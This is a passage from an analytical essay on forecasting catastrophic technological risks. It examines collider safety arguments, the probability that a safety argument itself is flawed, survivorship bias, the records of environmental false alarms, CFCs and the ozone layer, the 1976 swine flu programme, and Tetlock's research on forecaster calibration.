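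Rainer Plaga, a German physicist outside CERN, disagreed. His *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) described a black hole that would radiate little at first and later release enough energy to harm CERN or the whole Earth, without any observable effect on stars. Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that Plaga had used a formula for ordinary gravity at a scale where his own scenario ruled it out. The correct power was about a tenth of a microwatt, not 10¹⁶ watts. They also said their argument from white dwarfs would cover his scenario anyway. Plaga maintained that the two sides differed only in their starting assumptions, but Giddings and Mangano had identified an inconsistency within his scenario.

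Physicists have since repeated this analysis for more powerful colliders. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) examined a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and ruled out charged stable black holes there.

### Kent's criticism of the bounds

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge who had no stake in the experiments, accepted that the true risk was probably zero but objected to what the two 1999 reviews had called safe. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the risk were as high as their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, one disaster would be expected in that time, and the chance of destroying the Earth would be about 63%.

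Kent argued that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the bound allows. With six billion people alive, a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The table applies the same calculation to the Brookhaven panel's bounds, which depend on how closely the collisions on the Moon must resemble those in the collider.

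| Collisions behind the bound | Highest risk over ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at earlier accelerators' energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Very heavy nuclei meeting in space, at RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron on the Moon, at earlier accelerators' energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
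| Very heavy nuclei on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | No limit | No limit |

In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven panel put a bound of about one in 10,000 on the risk and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the panel removed such reassurances, tightened its figures tenfold and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It also stressed that its confidence rested mainly on theory. Kent thought relying on theory might be defensible, but noted that the panel had first made a different case in public. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation based on the revised paper, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. The leader of the CERN group, Alvaro De Rújula, told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

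Kent had the stronger argument. Multiplying probability by harm is standard in risk analysis, and the panel withdrew the wording he attacked. He cited a British rule on nuclear waste that treated a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people as the point at which efforts to reduce the risk could stop. By the same standard, the acceptable annual risk of killing everyone would be no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵, before counting future generations. Critics could reply that this ignores the benefits of research, and Kent conceded that a case for RHIC might weigh them against the risk, but the reviewers had not made that case. They knew the physics far better than most people but misinterpreted their own numbers.

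### The survivorship problem

The cosmic-ray argument treats the Earth's survival as evidence that dangerous collisions are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers would find their planet intact however common such collisions were. If cosmic rays triggered vacuum decay so often that a typical region of space lasted only 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would still all live in regions that had so far escaped it.

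Researchers can estimate the risk from strangelets and black holes by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us, such as other planets and old stars. This does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light that could warn us of it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, which was rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction had time to reach them. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They then assumed, from the Brookhaven panel's work, that nature causes them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which gave a bound for accelerators of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

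Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument from the Earth's age fails for most of the disasters in question. A strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so planets that form early and late run the same risk while life evolves. The Earth's formation date therefore gives no information about that risk. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes in the first version, and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

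Kent's other objections also applied to the extended paper. He argued that the factor of 1,000 fell to 10 under the panel's most cautious assumptions, which would raise the bound to one in 10 billion a year. At that level the expected toll would be 0.6 deaths a year, compared with 0.006 at one in a trillion. He did not consider even one in a trillion "reassuringly small", because the loss would include all future generations.

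### Argument failure

Everyone in these disputes was calculating how likely a disaster was if their reasoning was right. Ord and colleagues asked how much the chance of faulty reasoning adds. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases. The probability of each case is the chance of being in it, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if one is:

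P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only the first of these four quantities, P(X | A). Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

In this example, the risk is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the reported one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If that figure replaced one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a million.

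Ord and colleagues use evidence about scientific error to support the estimate that an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on correct doses. The argument by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give it a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error. Physics papers may contain fewer mistakes than medical ones, but the survivorship problem went unnoticed for RHIC's first five years.

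The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends on it just as heavily. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would be about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure. When a safety argument is flawed, people may still have other reasons to expect no disaster. Without the argument from the Moon, a strangelet would still have to meet the panel's four conditions, each of which specialists consider unlikely. The panel's point that refuting a limit does not make a strangelet more likely is therefore also a reason to doubt that this chance is high. It does not settle the question, because one mistake about how quarks behave could undermine several of the reasons together.

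For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of harm. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If CERN's argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming this without a specific argument would be overconfident, and said that the 2008 report should not be the last word.

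They also praised Giddings and Mangano for offering several arguments in sequence, because a disaster could happen only if all of them failed. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The arguments about black holes are not fully independent, but the calculation from white dwarfs deliberately does not rely on Hawking radiation.

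Some people object that allowing for flawed safety arguments would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They accept that their own paper might be wrong, but even with a 90% chance that safety reports deserve to be taken at face value, the estimate in the example would be about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

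### Scoring the forecasts

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000 and shut down in early 2026 to make way for a new collider on the same site. The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009, and CERN scheduled a long shutdown from mid-2026 to upgrade it. Neither machine has destroyed the Earth, but that is very little evidence of who judged the risk best.

Most of the critics never gave a probability, and those who did argued about bounds. A safe run cannot contradict a bound on the risk, and a short record without accidents does little to distinguish between small estimates. If one person had put the total risk from RHIC at one in a million and another at zero, the safe outcome would favour zero by a likelihood ratio of only 1.000001. It would barely count as evidence against even a 1% estimate.

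Survivorship weakens the evidence further. If either collider had destroyed the planet, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts, so anyone who checks the record will find that the machines were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the calculation should take this into account. If it does, the likelihood ratio between any two risk estimates is exactly one, and the safe record favors neither. The Shuttle record was informative because people were still alive to count the losses.

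A safe record is also evidence only against disasters that would have happened by now. Dar and colleagues considered a strangelet that might take up to billions of years to consume the Earth, and their bound was 100 times weaker for that case.

The physicists' smaller predictions are easier to check. Before RHIC opened, the Brookhaven panel said that collisions there would contain a lower density of protons and neutrons than those at earlier machines. It also made assumptions about how fast the products would travel. Measurements tested both and supported them. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei to test their comparison with a furnace in a similar way. The claim that black holes would be harmless has not been tested like this. Physicists have looked for black holes at the LHC and found none, so the claim still rests on theory and on evidence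 from white dwarfs.

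## Other disputed hazards and the effect of choosing cases

The five disputes described so far are well known partly because they were dramatic. Two involved fatal accidents, and the other three raised fears of an epidemic or the end of the world. Historians seldom write about a product that its makers called safe, that no critic objected to, and that turned out to be safe. Famous disputes may therefore give a poor idea of how well insiders and outsiders usually judge risks.

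A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of cases could matter. Suppose that insiders call 1,000 new technologies safe and are wrong about 20. Outsiders warn about 100 of the 1,000, including 15 of the dangerous ones. The insiders' assurances are right 98% of the time and the outsiders' warnings 15% of the time. A historian who collects disasters will find 20 cases, with insiders wrong in all of them and outsiders having warned in 15. A historian who collects false alarms will find 85 cases, with outsiders wrong in all of them. Neither historian could tell from these cases alone how often each group is right, even though both would have their facts right.

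Several researchers have gathered larger sets of cases by stated rules, which makes it easier to see what their selection does to the result.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease (BSE). In a closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors list the questions they asked each author: when scientists first gave a credible warning, what regulators did about it, what the action or inaction cost, and what others could learn. Effective action often came years or decades after the warning, and for some hazards it took over a century. The first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898.

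The editors found that people often treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there was no harm. Scientists identified BSE in 1986, but British researchers did not begin to test whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989, and they eventually found that cows did. Meanwhile the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, though nobody was looking for that evidence. The rule of three gives no upper limit on a risk when there have been no trials.

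The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added lead in petrol, tobacco smoke, vinyl chloride, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and other cases. Its editors concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act earlier, and that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

These histories are good evidence that firms can deny a hazard for decades, but they cannot show how often firms do so. Every case in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* was a "false negative", a real hazard that people failed to act on in time. For the second volume, the editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health. Some contributors also had a stake in the subject. Two contributors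 to the first volume worked at Greenpeace's research laboratories, and one of its editors was a former director of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, according to the biographies in the report.

The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, so the second volume included a proper search for them.

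### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The search began with Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, most of them from four publications. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the chapter in the 2013 volume, set two conditions for a genuine "regulatory false positive". Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The categories come out as follows:

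| Category | Reason for the label | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain or disputed evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics ignored other harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
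| False positive | Met both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the American swine flu programme of 1976, limits on food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The four false alarms are about 5% of the 88 cases, but that share depends heavily on the definitions. Excluding unregulated alarms makes sense in a study of regulation but not in a study of forecasts, because an alarm can be wrong even if no regulator acts on it, as with the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner labelled either real or false, 13% were false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 35% of 43 cases. If the 32 undecided cases proved false too, it would be 63% of 75 cases.

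The test for a real risk is also easier to pass than the test for a false one. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. A risk counted as real may be much smaller than the warning implied. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US government assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests. They also wrongly say that WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, left out human error.

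Their result is still useful evidence because the critics had picked these 88 cases as examples of needless alarm, so the list should have contained unusually many false alarms. It included second-hand smoke and lung cancer, which Hansen and Tickner label a real risk. Even if Cox is right about some of the 28, the critics' lists were unreliable. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

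Cases collected before their outcomes were known are a better guide to how often warnings are right. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. According to a Resources for the Future review of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That is a false alarm rate of 42%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths.

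Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. The amount of publicity made no difference. The pattern had notable exceptions, including Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* as a journalist and citizen.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

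Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers introduced as refrigerants to replace toxic or flammable ones such as ammonia. They later went into spray cans, foams and solvents. In June 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet light (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*).

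CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a lone oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way.

Molina and Rowland were outside experts who worked at a university and had no part in making CFCs. Later in 1974 they called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray, so from then on they also had a public position to defend. The insiders were scientists and managers at the producers, such as DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain. Before 1974 neither group had seen the danger. The European Environment Agency calls this ignorance, as distinct from uncertainty about a known possibility. A list of disputes omits such hazards as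 long as nobody suspects them.

Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* reports that American agencies moved in 1976 and 1977 to phase out non-essential uses of CFCs, while most European countries and Japan held back. By 1978 North America had eliminated nearly all CFCs from cosmetic and household sprays, which had accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. Growth in other uses then offset the reduction.

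Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that the leading chemical firms first opposed a binding international agreement and later supported one. DuPont (1986) said it had started looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and had reported in 1980 that several were suitable for some uses but not all. It later decided to stop making the most damaging CFCs by the end of the century. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, attributed the company's change of view to the best available science. But by then, producers with substitutes to sell stood to gain from a ban, so the company's commercial interest and the evidence supported the same position. The firms' opposition to a treaty was also a policy position rather than a forecast, so it does not show how well calibrated they were.

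The scientists did give forecasts, but these changed a good deal. *The Hole Story* (Reason, 1992), an article sceptical of the alarm, reports that Rowland and Molina predicted a loss of 7% to 13% of stratospheric ozone over a century. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that a National Research Council panel expected an eventual loss of 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, with half of the latter occurring in the next 30 years. A British government report doubted that such estimates meant much. By 1984, according to Reason, the National Academy of Sciences thought that total ozone might even increase. A reader that year could reasonably have concluded that the alarm was fading.

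In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. No model had predicted it, because the models left out reactions on icy cloud particles in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere, which convert chlorine into a form that destroys ozone quickly. The Castle Bravo designers had similarly left a reaction out of their yield prediction. According to *Ozone Layer Depletion*, ozone inside the hole was 45% below normal in October 1987, while a 1988 study put the worldwide loss since 1969 at 2%. Rowland and Molina were right about the mechanism, but the damage in Antarctica came much sooner than they or anyone else had forecast. Willi and colleagues note that scientists had expected noticeable losses only in the middle of the 21st century.

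In 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs. Governments later tightened it repeatedly, and it has ended almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. Models of a world without the treaty show severe global ozone loss by the mid-21st century. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 1.6 million US skin cancer deaths by 2165. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the escape. His own discovery had come from research with another purpose.

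### The swine flu alarm of 1976

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. As Hansen and Tickner recount, the strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Specialists believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The experts President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population.

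One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, only four of whom had even minor symptoms, and judged a pandemic very unlikely. A consumer group founded by Ralph Nader called the government alarmist.

About 40 million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The rate among vaccinated people was between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, compared with less than one in a million among unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

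The officials who raised this alarm were vaccination insiders, and they overestimated the threat their technology was meant to counter. An outside campaign group was closer to the truth. But a single outcome cannot show that the officials' judgment was unreasonable. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 5% chance of a repeat would have meant 3,500 expected deaths. The historical account gives no agreed probability, so the officials' forecast cannot be scored.

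### Telling a false alarm from an averted disaster

If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, either the warning was wrong or the action worked. Suppose that precautions would prevent a real disaster 90% of the time. The chance of seeing no disaster is then 90% if the warning was right and 100% if it was wrong. Someone who initially thought the warning was equally likely to be right or wrong should end up only 53% confident that it was wrong.

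To do better, researchers need to know what happened where people took no precautions. Swine flu is a clear case because the virus did not spread in the United States or abroad, even though about 160 million Americans went unvaccinated. Biologists got similar evidence about recombinant DNA when laboratories dropped most of their containment. Researchers could not observe what would have happened to the ozone layer if CFC use had continued, but they could measure the damage that occurred before the treaty took effect.

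Willi and colleagues calculate that the ozone hole would have been smaller if countries had started replacing CFCs in 1975, using the technology then available. A smaller hole would have been weaker evidence of the hazard, and sceptics could more easily have called the warning exaggerated. Some did so even after the hole appeared. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, including "destruction of the ozone layer", which they classed as a real risk.

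### Pollutants and sudden catastrophes

Most of the hazards in these collections are pollutants, drugs and foods. Their harm usually builds up over years and affects many people, so researchers can count the victims, compare exposed people with others and correct an early mistake. A collider disaster would have no early victims to count. Smaller failures give some warning before a reactor or Shuttle explodes, but the final accident can be over in minutes.

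Insiders' incentives also differ from case to case. A company could sell asbestos for decades before the cancers appeared, mostly in people who did not run the company. If physicists had ignited the atmosphere, they would have died with everyone else. A record of firms hiding slow harms to others may therefore overstate how far insiders will play down a sudden danger to themselves. But insiders can still be wrong when they have a great deal to lose, as NASA's managers did when they underestimated the risk of a crash about a thousandfold.

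Sorting warnings into true and false works reasonably well when the question is whether a chemical causes cancer, but badly when the warning is that a disaster has a small chance of happening. If experts correctly assign a 1% chance of disaster to each of 20 unrelated technologies, there is an 82% chance that none of the disasters occurs. A list of past alarms would then include 20 false ones, even though every estimate was right.

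## Where the cases agree and differ on who was better calibrated

This is how the estimates in the five main cases compare with what happened.

| Case | Insiders' estimate | Outsiders' estimate | Outcome | Can the outcome score them? | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | "Extremely unlikely", with no calculated probability | None in 1945; later worries without numbers | No ignition | Barely, but later measurements settled the physics | Insiders right; later critics too high |
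| Reactor accidents | General Electric (GE): 1 in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown. WASH-1400: 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Critics: over 400 times WASH-1400's risk | One partial core melt in about 3,840 US reactor-years | Roughly | GE far too low; WASH-1400 probably a little low; critics too high if they meant core melts |
| Recombinant DNA | From negligible to serious, without numbers | Mostly serious, without numbers | No documented public hazard in millions of experiments | Partly: it rules out regular accidents | Alarmed insiders too high, alarmed outsiders probably more so |
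| Space Shuttle | Managers: 1 in 100,000 per flight. Engineers, after Challenger: about 1 in 100 | 1 in 35 to 1 in 1,000, for boosters only | Two losses in 135 flights | Yes | Managers about a thousandfold too low; engineers close |
| Colliders | Upper bounds between 2 in 100 billion and 2 in 100 million for ten years of RHIC | Mostly no probability; Kent thought the true risk was probably zero | No disaster | No | Unknown |

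Only reactors and the Shuttle have failed often enough for us to score anyone's probabilities. Much of the difficulty is that the forecasts were vague. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess. Most of what people said about gene splicing is also too imprecise.

No group did best in every case. With reactors and the Shuttle, where the danger came from a machine and the people running it, the most optimistic insiders underestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand or more. With nitrogen and gut bacteria, where the danger depended on a fact of nature, specialists in the relevant science were mostly right or too cautious. Two cases of each kind are too few to rely on, and Castle Bravo is a counterexample, because its designers misjudged a nuclear reaction and underestimated the yield.

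### Why "insider" and "outsider" are poor units

WASH-1400, the best-known reactor estimate, could count as insiders' or outsiders' work, depending on how one classifies Norman Rasmussen. He came from a university, but the AEC paid him and most of his team were insiders, so the table treats WASH-1400 as insiders' work. Someone who treated it as outsiders' work could conclude from the same facts that outsiders were much better calibrated than the nuclear industry.

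The people who wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments raised the alarm about them, contrary to the expectation that insiders reassure and outsiders warn.

Sorting people into insiders and outsiders also hides most of the disagreement. Estimates from NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of a thousand, while the engineers' figure for the whole vehicle and Teledyne's for the boosters differed by less than a factor of three. GE and E. P. Epler both belonged to the nuclear establishment, yet their figures for a failed shutdown differed by a factor of about 400 billion. People in the same profession can also disagree. Neil and colleagues found toxicologists sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, though much of their work depends on that question.

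### Stake

Incentives may predict people's errors better than where they worked. GE sold reactors and NASA's managers had funding to protect, and both gave risk estimates that were far too low. Engineers at Marshall and advisers to the AEC had less to gain from a low estimate and were much more accurate.

Recombinant DNA fits this explanation worst, because the scientists who stood to gain overestimated the danger. Their fear of government regulation may have given them a reason to look careful, but if a stake can push people either way, knowing someone's stake doesn't help predict which way they will err.

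Specialists can also have a professional interest in alarm. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues suspected that specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons would exaggerate it because it made their own subject important, but the specialists overestimated it less than other forecasters did. When specialists put the chance that a country would declare itself a nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

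The forecasters were promised anonymity, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. NASA's officials had to defend their figure before Congress. Having a stake in a technology may therefore distort the numbers organisations publish more than it distorts their experts' private beliefs.

### Calculation against judgment

In the Shuttle case, Teledyne and the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, based their risk estimates on the failures of earlier rockets and came far closer to the actual failure rate than managers who preferred engineering judgment.

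The reactor case fits the pattern worst, because calculation produced both WASH-1400's fairly good figure and GE's absurd one. GE's calculation left out shared causes of failure, which Epler's much rougher estimate allowed for.

Both laypeople and experts can overlook what a diagram leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students looked at a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have raised the "other" share to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the gaps.

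Asking experts for the probability of each part and multiplying the answers may not help, even when the list of parts is complete. In a 1988 experiment, probabilities that researchers had assembled in this way were no better calibrated than direct guesses. Multiplication also magnifies any bias in the simple estimates. If an expert puts each of four factors at half its true value, the product is 16 times too low. The method does make experts' answers more consistent, and it spares them from guessing a product. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) illustrates this appeal with a pack of cards. Most people can see that the chance of drawing an ace is 4/52 and that the chance of then drawing another is 3/51, but few could guess the product, about 0.0045.

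In a 1976 statement that Slovic and colleagues quote, John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued that no theoretical argument could support a probability between one in 10,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year, because the analysis was too likely to contain a serious error. WASH-1400's core-melt figure was in that range and has held up reasonably well, but this became clear only after decades of reactor operation.

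Counting past failures avoids some of these problems because the count includes failures whose causes nobody had thought of. But the bomb's designers, the gene splicers and the collider physicists had no record of past failures to count.

### Learning from small failures and experiments

Biologists revised their estimates within a few years, once they had results from experiments on the standard laboratory strain, and nuclear physicists replaced a guess about nitrogen with measurements.

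The Shuttle program before the Challenger accident fits the idea that groups learn in this way least well of all the cases. NASA had plenty of feedback from its damaged O-rings but mistook this sign of danger for evidence of safety.

According to Wright and colleagues, people learn to give good probabilities when they get regular feedback on their judgments and have a reason to care. American weather forecasters are in this position and are very well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than lay people at judging how often particular hands come up. The researchers thought the dealers had no motive to keep track. NASA's managers, like the dealers, had nobody scoring their estimates.

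People can also distort the feedback on their own predictions. Wright and colleagues borrow the example of a busy waiter who decides which customers look like poor tippers, serves them badly, and then receives poor tips. Safety precautions can have the opposite effect, making a sound warning look like a false alarm by preventing the harm. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because their forecasts do not affect the weather.

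The collider case cannot properly test the explanation. Physicists learned from RHIC's first years how slowly collision products can move, but they have no direct evidence on whether a microscopic black hole would evaporate.

### Overconfidence on both sides

The critics and defenders of WASH-1400 agreed that its stated uncertainty was too small. Slovic and colleagues add that Rasmussen's team set its ranges by a procedure that psychologists had already found to make people overconfident. In experiments, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them.

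Experts are also overconfident when they have to go beyond their data. Two researchers asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. When the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved its problems. About one in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir first fills, yet builders typically did not calculate the chance of failure.

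Atmospheric ignition fits this explanation worst. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were, if anything, underconfident, since their safety margin was wider than they had calculated.

Knowing that experts are overconfident does not show which way their central estimate is wrong. For very small probabilities, however, allowing for more uncertainty usually raises the risk, as Ord and colleagues argued about colliders. Suppose someone in 1985 was 90% sure that NASA's managers were right about the Shuttle and thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure was one in 100. That person's overall estimate should have been

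0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000 per flight, which is 100 times the managers' figure.

### Tetlock's forecasting studies

Five cases cannot show which of these explanations is right, because each explanation fits some cases and fails on others. Researchers have much larger samples of forecasts about politics. Tetlock began collecting them in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Tetlock scored their calibration and how well they told likely events from unlikely ones.

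The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* were badly overconfident. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and both had trouble beating simple rules such as extrapolating from past rates. Tetlock and colleagues reject the common summary of the book as proof that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

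In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began a tournament among five research teams. It used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by enough that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

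The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour of training in probability. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure of their answers and right 63.3% of the time, but when they were completely certain, they were right only 84% of the time. Training cut the overconfidence of people working alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. But forecasters who called themselves expert on a question were hardly more accurate, and extra years in the tournament did not improve calibration.

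Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed accurate two years in a row, which is hard to explain by luck.

It is much less clear that superforecasters beat experts. A common claim is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the consultancy Arb, traces this claim to a comparison between the project's best method of combining forecasts and a thinly traded prediction market for analysts. A similar market for the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market. The reviewers found few direct comparisons of forecasters and experts, and in the best of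 them forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Good Judgment, the company that markets superforecasting, has acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

The long-range study with Karvetski comes closer to the time spans that matter for technological risk. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change over the same periods. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022. Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than non-specialists on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border conflicts did no better than other people on borders (0.097 against 0.092). *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports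 that the nuclear specialists' advantage grew with the time span. Over 25 years, they had about a 97% chance of ranking a country that went nuclear above one that did not, compared with 89% for generalists.

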